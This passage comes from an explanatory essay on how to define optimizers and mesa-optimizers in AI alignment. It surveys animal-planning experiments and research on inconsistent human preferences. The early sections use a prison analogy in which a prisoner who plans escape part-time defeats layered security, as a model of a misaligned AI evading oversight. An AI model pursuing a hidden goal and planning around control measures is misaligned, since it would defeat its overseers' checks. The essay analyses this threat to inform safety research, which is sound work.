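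Mikulik thought humans were a fairly odd example, because developers are unlikely to train AI systems for anything like reproductive success. He still considered them relevant, because AI systems might represent their objectives in roughly the way humans do. He expected this if progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power. If it came mainly from new designs with specialised parts, he expected more explicit objectives.

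### Alice, Bob and Carol

In a comment under Barnett's post, the person who had raised the debtor example gives the best defence of "at least sometimes". The commenter asks the reader to imagine designing a prison for three prisoners.

Alice is obsessed with escaping from prison. She eats, sleeps, works and makes friends only to the extent that this helps her get out, and she spends every free moment thinking about how to do it. Carol reads books from the prison library, socializes and works. She doesn't work on escaping, although she would walk out if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. He spends about half of that hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds, at moments scattered through the day. He spends the other half sitting quietly in his cell just before he goes to sleep, thinking hard about how to break out.

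Bob is psychologically more like Carol than Alice, since he and Carol do the same kinds of things for the same reasons for 96% of the day, while Alice is hardly a believable person. But the prison's designer has to treat Bob like Alice, because both will plan an escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If Carol can leave only when all five happen to fail together, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but a prisoner who plans will try to make them all fail at once. Alice will probably find a way sooner than Bob, but the comment treats this as a difference of degree.

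The commenter concluded that explicit optimization for a misaligned goal matters whenever it explains more than a vanishingly small part of a system's behaviour. This answers Barnett's reply about the debtor, because even if he is right that people rarely optimize explicitly, half an hour of explicit optimization a day can be enough to escape from prison.

The example only partly supports Byrnes's definition, because Carol presumably makes plans too. If she reserves a library book or arranges to work the same shift as a friend, she is using foresight to pursue a goal, so she is an optimizer by Byrnes's wording, like the other two. Bob is dangerous because he plans to escape. Byrnes's definition leaves out the misaligned goal that the commenter's test includes.

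Bob's goal is also unusually steady, so each night he can build on what he learned the day before. Another prisoner might spend Monday evening planning a tunnel, Tuesday preparing for a parole hearing and Wednesday working out how to get a better cell. He would plan as much as Bob but be less likely to break out. The story therefore justifies counting systems that plan only occasionally as optimizers, but not systems whose goals are inconsistent. How inconsistent an optimizer's goals can be is a separate question.

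Shah replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition. An AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its intended objective does not, and this can happen whether or not the system fully fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. But he thought solutions often do depend on the definition. Someone who accepts the strict definition may try to make a network safe by finding the objective in its weights and checking it. Shah didn't think this would work on a system like Bob.

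### A definition made to fit

An obvious objection to Byrnes's note is that, as he said himself, he wrote it to get the result he wanted. Someone who asks whether humans are optimizers learns nothing about humans if the answer is yes because the definition was designed to include them.

This complaint is unfair to Byrnes, who was telling readers how he would use a word in one post and did not present the definition as evidence about people. It does apply to anyone who cites the definition to prove that humans are optimizers.

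The definition still has some content. It doesn't mention humans, and it would exclude them if they never used predictions to choose their actions. The same test includes chess programs that look ahead and excludes thermostats and bottle caps. People pass it easily, since nobody in the debate denied that they sometimes plan. It is harder to say what counts as planning and how much of it people do.

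### Optimizers as a convenient description

A commenter in a related discussion raised a more radical objection, that nothing is really an optimizer. On this view, natural selection is a pattern in the world, and "optimizer" is an approximate description that humans find convenient. Anyone who tries to make the description exact has to keep adding corrections until it is as complicated as the world itself. The commenter said that people aren't optimizers either, and are only described that way for convenience.

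This commenter sees recognizing a mesa-optimizer as a choice about how to view a system. If a network that recognizes cats began to model the world of cats and make plans, an observer would find complicated arithmetic that produced surprisingly competent behaviour, with no neurons labelled "world model" or "planning algorithm". The observer might describe the same neurons equally well as a search or as a set of habits. The commenter concludes that researchers should ask when it becomes useful to model a system as an optimizer, instead of when the system crosses a line. Another reader identified this with the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

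Mikulik partly agreed. He thought that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective would be a "leaky abstraction", one that fails in some cases. But he saw an advantage in descriptions that refer to a system's internal workings. Someone who knows only that a system appears to pursue a goal doesn't know why that description works or when it will stop working. If they also know that the system chooses by evaluating how well each option serves the goal, they can expect trouble where the evaluation is badly connected to the rest of the system. He also pointed out that human goals are more than a matter of interpretation, since neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain and people experience their own goals directly.

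The objection is persuasive about borderline cases and about attempts to sum up a whole person in one objective. It is weaker against the foresight-based definition, which depends on whether a prediction affected what someone did. Suppose a debtor works out that cancelling a holiday would clear a loan by June, and cancels it for that reason. Saying that the debtor planned this may be convenient for an observer, but it is also a claim about what caused the cancellation, and it would be false if the debtor had instead cancelled because of a sprained ankle.

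### Searches without foresight

Read literally, Byrnes's definition excludes evolution, because evolution works without foresight. Yet his own post calls evolution a base optimizer for the whole brain.

Gradient descent is a similar case. It calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples, which is a kind of prediction. But it doesn't predict what the finished network might do in the world, or compare one course of training with another. If its prediction is too limited to count as foresight, then gradient descent, the process that produces mesa-optimizers, is not an optimizer either.

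Search without foresight can be spread across a group of animals. A reader of Barnett's follow-up noted that ants search through a pattern of behaviour distributed across many individuals, whether or not any single ant searches. In rare cases, the same pattern leads them to walk in a continuous circle called a death spiral, which would be hard to guess from the basic pattern.

Natural selection is at least as standard an example of an optimizer as a human being, and Yudkowsky's essays treated it as one in 2008. If a definition fails whenever it excludes a standard example, as the argument for including humans assumes, then Byrnes's definition also fails because it excludes natural selection.

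The simplest solution is to read Byrnes's note as defining only the inner system, the one that plans, and to let "base optimizer" keep its older, broader meaning. The distinction between selective and predictive optimization makes this explicit. One reader of *Optimisation* described evolution as a selective process that creates predictive optimizers "all the way down", since even cells and nematode worms can learn. In this usage, evolution and a person planning a holiday are both optimizers, but Byrnes's definition applies only to the person.

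## What foresight and planning require

Byrnes's note does not explain how to recognise foresight or planning. Foresight means using a prediction of what an action would lead to in deciding whether to take it. Planning means comparing possible actions, or sequences of actions, by their predicted outcomes before acting. To plan, a system has to meet four conditions:

1. It has a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to before the system has taken it.
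2. It considers at least two options, one of which may be doing nothing.
3. It compares the predicted outcomes against a goal.
4. Its choice depends on the comparison, so a different prediction could have led to a different action.

Suppose someone with an interview at 10:00 can catch a train at 8:15 or 8:45. They work out that the later train would get them there at 10:05, so they take the earlier one. This meets all four conditions. If they would have caught the 8:15 anyway out of habit, the fourth condition fails, even if they looked up the arrival times. That condition is the hardest to check because it concerns what the person would have done with a different timetable.

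The conditions don't mention consciousness, language or mental pictures. A chess program that looks ahead meets all four.

### Instinct, habit and formula

Animals often prepare for the future without predicting it. Dennett's *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) describes an experiment on beavers, whose dams can take months to build. A researcher played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. According to Dennett, beavers hate the sound and will try anything to stop it. The experiment shows only that the beavers weren't aiming to make a pond, since they could still have covered the loudspeakers as part of a plan to stop the sound.

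Migration is a clearer case of instinct. Some German populations of the blackcap, a small warbler, fly southwest towards Africa for the winter, while others fly west to Britain. When researchers bred the birds in captivity, the young headed in the same direction as their parents. Their heading suits the coming winter, but they inherited it rather than choosing it by comparing destinations.

Habits, unlike instincts, are learned, but they too can run without prediction. The psychologist William James described people who go upstairs to change for dinner and end up in bed by mistake. Each step of undressing triggers the next, whatever the person intended.

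A missile can predict without planning. Suppose a target is crossing at right angles to the missile's line of sight at 300 metres per second, and the missile flies at 900. To hit the target, the missile must aim ahead of it by the angle whose sine is 300/900, about 19.5 degrees. A guidance computer that calculates this angle from the formula has in effect predicted where the target will be, but it hasn't planned, because it has considered only one heading. Another computer might plan by simulating every heading from 0 to 40 degrees in half-degree steps, estimating how widely each would miss, and choosing the best. It would also arrive at 19.5 degrees, so both missiles would fly the same course.

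Natural selection compares many options without predicting their consequences. A wheat breeder who expects droughts in twenty years can keep a hardy but low-yielding variety until then. Natural selection can't favour a variety for its ability to survive a drought that hasn't happened yet. If the hardy plants leave fewer offspring in the meantime, they may disappear before the drought arrives.

### Dennett's creatures

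Dennett arranged these possibilities in what he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. *Darwinian creatures* are on the ground floor. Their behaviour is fixed at birth and improves only over generations. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards. *Popperian creatures* test actions internally first and discard the bad ones. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

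Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures respond differently to a frozen pond between them and their food. A Darwinian creature crosses or stays back according to an inherited tendency, and caution spreads if the bold ones drown. A Skinnerian creature walks out, falls through and, if it survives, avoids the ice next time. A Popperian creature predicts that the ice will break and walks around the pond.

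The internal test is useful only if it tends to favour the actions that the world would reward. Dennett argued that this requires the creature to have plenty of information about its surroundings, organised so that the information can affect its choice. He warned against imagining a miniature copy of the world in the head, with a little hot stove that burns a little finger. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) calls these internal trials "offline" experiments. It also summarises the next floor, occupied by *Gregorian creatures*, which use social tools, especially language.

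Dennett called the tower outrageously oversimplified, and later admitted that he had said too little about how evolution could have produced each new kind of creature. The labels also fit particular decisions better than whole animals. Dennett placed humans among the Popperian creatures, but noted that people also follow many mindless routines. This makes the tower compatible with Byrnes's "at least sometimes".

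### Deliberative and reactive control

A proposal posted on an AI alignment forum instead distinguishes deliberations from reactions. A *deliberation* is a process that generates candidates, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and turns the result into activity. A *reaction* is the special case with only one candidate. Repeating either produces control. By these definitions, a thermostat is a reactive controller, while a chess program is a deliberative one because it weighs several moves each turn.

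Natural selection counts as deliberative under this proposal, because there are many variants and reproduction promotes some of them. Some bacteria also count, because they try different directions and tend to continue in those with more sugar. The formula-guided missile is reactive even though it predicts. Deliberation in this sense therefore requires options and a criterion, while planning also requires a world model.

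| | Predicts what will happen | Doesn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Compares options** | Chess program, missile that simulates headings | Natural selection |
| **Has one response** | Missile that uses a formula | Thermostat |

A reader in a related discussion argued that bacteria are not optimizers. The reader said that evolution optimizes bacteria, and that animals become optimizers when they plan using internal representations of the world. When someone asked about fish, sea cucumbers and plants, the reader suggested testing whether a change in reward can lastingly change an organism's strategy, even while the reward is absent. Psychologists had already used a test of this kind on animals, and a simple model of learning explains why it works.

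### Two ways to learn a route

Suppose an animal can take route A, which leads to food worth 10, or route B, which leads to food worth 6. After enough visits, it always takes A. It might have learned to do this in either of two quite different ways.

A *model-based* learner knows what each route leads to and how much each food is worth, and it works out the value of a route when it needs to choose. A *model-free* learner stores only a number for each route, which summarises how rewarding that route has been. After each visit it adjusts the number by

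change in stored value = *α* × (reward received − stored value),

where *α* is the learning rate. With *α* at 0.2, the number moves a fifth of the way towards the latest reward.

Now suppose the food at the end of A has spoiled and is worth nothing. The animal finds this out elsewhere, perhaps by eating food from the same batch. A model-based learner combines two facts, that A leads to this food and that this food is now worthless, and takes B at once. A model-free learner still has 10 stored for A, because it hasn't been back there. The stored value falls to 8 after one visit, 6.4 after a second and 5.12 after a third. It is then lower than B's 6, so the learner switches to B after three wasted visits.

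The number of wasted visits depends on the learning rate. If *α* were 0.5, one visit would reduce the stored value to 5 and the learner would switch immediately. Quick adjustment after a bad experience therefore does not prove that an animal plans. Changing course before going back to A would be better evidence of planning.

Model-free learning needs little computation. With three possible turns at each of ten junctions, there are 59,049 routes. A planner that compared them all would have to predict where each one leads, whereas a model-free learner looks up three numbers at each junction. However, those numbers may be out of date.

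### Spoiling the reward

In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson applied this logic to rats. They trained each rat to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or mixed pellets, and gave it the other kind when it wasn't pressing. They then took the lever away and taught each rat to dislike one of the two foods. When they brought the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats pressed less if they had been taught to dislike the food the lever had delivered.

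The final test involved no food, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing led to something unpleasant. The rats that disliked the other food had gone through the same kind of aversion training, so a general loss of appetite or energy doesn't explain the difference. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike. Such experiments, called devaluation tests, bear most directly on the first and fourth conditions, prediction and its effect on the choice. They reveal less about how many options the animal considers, since a rat may compare only pressing with not pressing.

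Dickinson and Nicola Clayton later ran similar tests on western scrub-jays, crow-family birds that hide food and return for it. Jays that had just eaten their fill of one food searched mainly where they had hidden the other. But a simple association could produce the same result, as a later study of children illustrates. The children watched one adult put toys in two boxes and another adult take one toy out. Those under 20 months mostly chose the empty box, perhaps because they had seen a toy there twice.

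To separate the two explanations, Clayton and Dickinson had jays hide three peanuts and three dog kibbles in each of two trays. The birds then recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the kibbles from the second. The first tray had now been paired with peanuts six times, three at hiding and three at recovery, but held only kibbles. The second had been paired with peanuts only three times but still held them. The experimenters fed some of the birds kibble until they no longer wanted it, and secretly emptied both trays so that smell couldn't guide the search. A bird that followed the stronger association would look for peanuts in the first tray, but these jays searched mostly in the second. They seem to have expected a particular food in a particular place, and a stored value alone cannot produce that expectation.

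### Breakfast for jays

In these tests the consequence follows the action immediately. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can act for a need they don't yet have. Raby and colleagues challenged this in 2007 by testing whether scrub-jays would provide for the next morning.

For six days, each jay spent its mornings in one of two compartments. One always provided breakfast and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store any. On the sixth evening they unexpectedly received whole pieces of food and could hide them in either compartment. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, reports that the eight birds stored about 16 items on average in the compartment without breakfast and about 5 in the other. In a second experiment, the compartments had offered different foods, and the jays tended to store in each one the food it had lacked.

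The jays couldn't have learned this from the results of earlier storing, because they had only one chance to store anything. But Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, discuss another explanation, called compensatory caching. Jays may tend to hide food wherever they have found little of it before. This would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves, without requiring the jays to plan ahead. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to 2 km from the tree before hiding them.

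Amodio and colleagues devised a schedule that would separate the two explanations. On nine successive days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation while the food alternated between two kinds. One compartment might offer peanuts, then macadamia nuts, then peanuts again, and would offer macadamia nuts on the tenth day if the pattern continued. A bird planning for that day should store peanuts there, while a bird making up for past shortages should store macadamia nuts. The jays instead spread their food evenly, and did so again in a second experiment that alternated food with no food.

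This result counts against compensatory caching but is only weak evidence against planning. To predict the tenth day, a jay would have had to notice two overlapping cycles after seeing each combination of compartment and food only once or twice. A bird might fail at that and still know that a compartment which never provides breakfast won't provide it tomorrow.

However, the original finding has not held up well in other species. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on the crow family, reports that it did not replicate in Canada jays. Tests of whether animals prepare for needs that differ from their current ones have given mixed results. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists apparent successes in scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys, and apparent failures in rats and rhesus macaques.

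### Ravens that save tools

Jays evolved to store food, so a specialised instinct could always explain how they store it. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, avoided this problem by giving five ravens tasks with no counterpart in their natural lives. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to release food, and to trade a token with a person for food. Later, with neither the apparatus nor the trading partner in sight, they could pick from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. They had to wait 15 minutes before using what they had taken.

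On average, the ravens chose the stone and used it successfully in 79% of trials. They chose the token 143 times out of 144 and traded about 78% of those tokens. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. When the tray also contained a small piece of food they could eat at once, they still chose the useful object about 73% of the time.

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking this was planning and not habit. All the birds chose the useful object in the first trial of each task, before they had experienced its delay. When the experimenters removed the delay, the ravens passed up the small reward every time. If the stone or token had a fixed value for them, the delay should have made no difference.

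Johan Lind (2018) showed in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that a program with no model of the future behaves in much the same way. The program learns how rewarding each action has been in each situation, as the model-free learner does with its routes. It also learns how valuable each object or situation is in itself. It updates both estimates by moving them a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever comes next.

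The second kind lets value spread backwards from the food. Suppose the food is worth 6 and the apparatus starts at 0. One success raises the apparatus's value to 1.2. The next time the stone leads to the apparatus, the stone gains a fifth of that 1.2. After enough trials the stone is worth nearly as much as the food, just as a click becomes rewarding to a pet whose trainer always follows it with a treat.

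Lind simulated 500 animals in the raven experiments and in an earlier study in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools. The simulated animals came to prefer the useful objects, and those in the raven experiments passed up the small reward to get them. They also did better in the raven experiments than in the ape study, as the real animals had. The ravens had more training and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed the second kind of number, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the useful objects and increasingly took the small reward.

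His model also counters both arguments against habit. By the first trial, training had already made the stone and the token valuable. When there was no delay, every correct choice led straight to a reward, which strengthened the preference. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones, possibly because the real ones had long experience of people and experiments. The model shows that the experiments could not rule out that ravens learn in this way, but it doesn't prove that they do.

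*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to other critics, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind pointed out that his program meets this definition, even though it cannot simulate different outcomes. The definition describes what an animal achieves, not how, so it can't settle whether ravens use foresight.

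A stored value is a prediction in a limited sense, because it estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a learner that compares such values does choose between options. But the value contains no information about what the reward will be or how the action brings it about. If the learner discovers that a certain food has spoiled, it cannot tell which of its values to lower. It therefore does not meet the first condition, although it comes closer than a thermostat does.

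### A stricter test on crows

A better experiment would first pair several tools with reward, then vary which one the animal is about to need. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment. The team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier results, and they registered their design in advance. They had reason to be strict, because a study of children had shown that the simpler test could mislead. Children under five who had seen a problem chose at random between two high-value objects, although they remembered the problem well and only one of the objects would solve it.

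The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practised a fixed sequence with the tube. They saw it with food inside, chose an object in another compartment five minutes later, and gained access to the tube ten minutes after that. In the test, the crows saw the platform or the dispenser instead, and had to choose between the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of apple. The stick had earned them the most food in this sequence, so a crow that relied on past value should have kept choosing it.

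A crow choosing at random would average two correct choices out of ten. One crow made nine, two made seven, and the fourth made three. The three successful birds did better than chance even if the tools are counted as the only real options. Four birds is a small sample, and five others had dropped out during training.

A single stored value for each tool can't explain this performance, but a learned link between each apparatus and its tool might. A crow that remembers the platform could simply reach for the stone. Boeckle and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. They suggested removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that wanted the stone for later use should then take the apple. This test resembles devaluation, but it makes the action useless instead of spoiling the food.

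### How far ahead, and for how many futures

An animal that passes such a test might still have much less foresight than a person. One difference is whether it plans before moving or works things out along the way. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* separates the two by excluding trials in which a crow carried its tool to one apparatus, inspected it and went on to another. In the remaining trials, two crows chose correctly 12 times out of 14 and 14 times out of 18, where guessing would be right about half the time, so they had apparently decided before setting off.

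Another difference is whether an animal can prepare for more than one possible outcome. The four conditions require a prediction for each option, but that prediction may be a single guess. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) used a tube that splits into two exits, so a treat dropped in at the top may fall out of either. In earlier research, four-year-old children immediately and consistently put a hand under each exit, while two-year-olds and great apes covered only one. Later studies of primates have had mixed results.

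Of the 12 elephants that Hope and colleagues tested, only one regularly covered both exits of the tube with her trunk, in 89 of her 299 trials alone. The others may not have understood that a treat could come out of either exit. But the researchers pointed out that an elephant that always covers the same exit still gets half the treats, so it may understand the tube and be content with half.

Planners may also need to predict their own performance, as when someone leaves early because they know they get lost easily. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, a 2026 study of macaques, found that the monkeys could simulate their own future decisions to some extent, though less well than people.

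Foresight varies in several ways, including how far ahead it reaches, how many outcomes it allows for and whether it accounts for the planner's own mistakes. An animal or a machine can succeed at a task through an instinct, a stored value or a formula, so success doesn't show how much foresight it has. An experimenter can learn more by changing what an action leads to, or what its result is worth, and watching whether the behaviour changes before the subject can learn from new rewards.

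## How inconsistent an optimizer's goals may be

Byrnes's foresight-based definition allows an optimizer to have inconsistent goals but doesn't specify how inconsistent they can be. There must be some limit, because a system whose goals changed at every moment could not pursue any of them.

A person's preferences are consistent if one utility function fits them all, so that each outcome has a fixed score and the person always prefers the outcome with the higher score. The preferences must be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. They must also stay the same over time and not depend on how someone describes the options or asks about them.

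### The money pump

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No scores can fit these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Such a person can also lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor choosing between three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth more to them than an extra $500. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them than the better title. They start with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap: A for C, C for B, and B for A. After three swaps the professor has contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

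A professor who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. They can predict that if they swapped C for B, they would then pay to get A back. That would leave them with A and less money, which they like less than C, so they pay $20 for C and refuse the next swap.

But Gustafsson also describes a trap that works on people who think ahead. The contracts are the same, but the dean first offers to end the meeting for $20 and leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses to pay, the dean will offer B for free, and if they refuse B, C for free. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. They prefer C to A, so if they refused B, they would take C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and they would rather have A and be $20 poorer. So their faulty preferences lead them to pay $20 to keep a contract they already had, even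 though they think ahead.

### When the reward gets close

Preferences can also change with time alone. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the value of a future reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. A simple formula, much steeper than most people's impatience, is

value = amount / (1 + days).

Someone who discounts in this way can choose between 100 on one day and 110 on the next.

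| Days until the 100 is due | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110, due a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 36.67 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 |

A month before the 100 is due, they prefer to wait the extra day for the 110. Nine days before, they are indifferent, and after that they prefer the 100. On the day itself, they would sell their claim to 110 tomorrow for any sum above 55, so a trader could buy it for 60.

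Discounting alone doesn't cause the reversal. If a reward lost 5% of its value with each day of delay, the 110 would always be worth 4.5% more than the 100, however soon they were due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* treats present-biased preferences as one of several reasons a series of choices can go badly even though each made sense when the person made it.

### Do people choose in circles?

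In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce circular choices in the laboratory using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each of the others had a 1/24 higher chance of winning than the one before and a prize 25 cents smaller, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards stated the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as a shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and the last.

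Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose early choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student took the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had circular majority choices, and by Tversky's test the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

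Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that the options a person picks most often can form a cycle even if the person never has circular preferences. They describe a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks whichever is nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her ranking is transitive on any one day but changes from day to day.

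A stricter test allows for such changes. If *P*(*x*, *y*) is how often someone chooses *x* over *y*, then a person who always has some transitive ranking must satisfy

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% looks more orderly but fails, because their total is 1.1. If they prefer *x* to *y* 90% of the time and *y* to *z* 90% of the time, both preferences must hold at least 80% of the time, so they should choose *x* over *z* at least that often.

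By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Again, only one student departed significantly from transitivity.

Other experiments complicate both accounts. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people follow the kind of rule Tversky's student described. But in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a paradox in which the first lottery is more likely to pay more than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. This happens, for example, with three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. In each of the three pairings, one lottery beats the other in five of the nine possible combinations.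 Anyone who always picks the more likely winner will choose in a circle, and Butler and Pogrebna found that circular choices could be the most common pattern. They still found evidence of cycles after considering explanations based on transitive preferences that vary at random.

People probably have circular preferences in some specially designed situations, but Tversky's experiment is weaker evidence of this than its fame suggests. The reanalysis preserves transitivity by letting people's rankings change from one moment to the next. A single fixed utility function doesn't allow that, so even under the reanalysis people aren't fully consistent.

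### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

A person's preference can also depend on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

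On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 were inconsistent at every opportunity, pricing the riskier bet higher whenever they had chosen the safer one from a pair. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness can't explain the result.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the risk. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The reversals were less frequent when students stated a buying price. They also occurred among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

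In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Eleven still made reversals, and the experimenters tried to talk them out of these. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how a money pump would work on them, and two refused to change anything.

A transcript of one such interview shows the pump working. The student preferred a safe bet, a nearly certain 400 points, to a risky bet for 1,600, but he valued the safe bet at 400 points and the risky one at 550. Lichtenstein sold him the risky bet for 550, traded him the safe bet for it, and bought the safe bet back for 401. The student had lost 149 points and laughed at his own reasoning. He said he might change something, but he still insisted that he would be happier playing the safe bet.

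Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't think this had to be irrational. A rough method of pricing saves effort, and others usually can't exploit it.

### A score for consistency

These experiments use situations designed to expose inconsistency. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured inconsistency in more ordinary choices made by 1,182 adults from a panel meant to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided a budget between two accounts in each of 25 problems. The price of a point differed between the accounts and changed from problem to problem. At the end, the computer picked one problem and paid out the points in one of its two accounts, with each account equally likely.

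Suppose someone has 60 tokens to spend. In one problem, a point costs 1 token in account X and 2 in account Y, and they buy 10 points in X and 25 in Y. In another problem the prices are reversed, and they buy 25 in X and 10 in Y. Each time, they could have bought the other combination for only 45 tokens, so the first choice implies that they prefer the first combination to the second, and the second choice implies the reverse. The contradiction would disappear if their budgets were a quarter smaller, so they score 0.75 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent.

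The average score was 0.881, meaning budgets would have had to be about 12% smaller to remove the contradictions. Younger, richer and better educated people scored higher on average. Among people in charge of their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of general decision-making ability, but we can't tell from the comparison whether consistency made anyone richer.

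Consistent choices can also be foolish. Someone who put every point into account X would score a perfect 1 for consistency, even though this often means buying the more expensive points for no better chance of payment. When Choi and colleagues used a score that also penalises such choices, the average fell to 0.733.

### What a plan needs

People with inconsistent preferences still make plans. A person making a plan compares a few possible outcomes, so they need a goal that ranks those outcomes while they are planning. For the plan to succeed, the goal usually also has to last until they have carried it out. They don't need a single ranking that covers every outcome for a lifetime. A student whose choices between Tversky's gambles went in a circle could still plan to attend all five sessions.

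Under the discounting formula, someone who decides a month ahead to wait for the 110 will keep to the plan for 21 days, then prefer the 100 and abandon the plan. If they foresee the change, they can ask for a binding agreement in advance, though by this formula they would pay at most 0.21 for it. Foresight can therefore help someone pursue a goal they know they will later abandon.

Inconsistency does interfere with planning when the options being compared are the ones in conflict. If all three contracts are available, the professor can't pick the best, because each is worse than another. Gustafsson considers a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes paying $20 to keep contract A, but allows A, B and C, so the professor's preferences rule out some mistakes without determining which contract to choose.

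An optimizer's goals may therefore conflict from one occasion to the next, provided some goal lasts long enough to guide an action. Even a goal that lasts only an afternoon is enough for planning dinner, though building a house requires one that lasts much longer.

### Goals made up afterwards

One objection is that if goals can change freely, anything can be said to pursue one. Someone who resolves to save money and then buys shoes could be said to have had the goal of buying shoes at that moment, and a falling leaf could be said to have a new goal at every point of its fall. Saying that a brick perfectly maximizes "doing what it does" has the same defect, since the description fits any object.

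The solution is to identify the goal from evidence other than the act it is supposed to explain. For the shopper, the evidence might be a search for their size that morning, or a trip to a second shop when the first was closed. A goal inferred from such evidence could turn out to be wrong, unlike the leaf's supposed goals, each of which an observer infers from the movement it is meant to explain. The adviser's reason for choosing a meeting place can also be identified independently, since anyone with her timetable could predict her choice before she made it.

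Inconsistency can be explained away just as easily. The professor might say that they prefer B to "A for $20, when I could have had it for nothing", and so avoid the trap. Gustafsson replies that if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices will count as inconsistent. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever a rational person would have to be indifferent between them. This rules out the professor's excuse, but it requires a judgement about what a rational person may care about.

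### Whether capable agents become consistent

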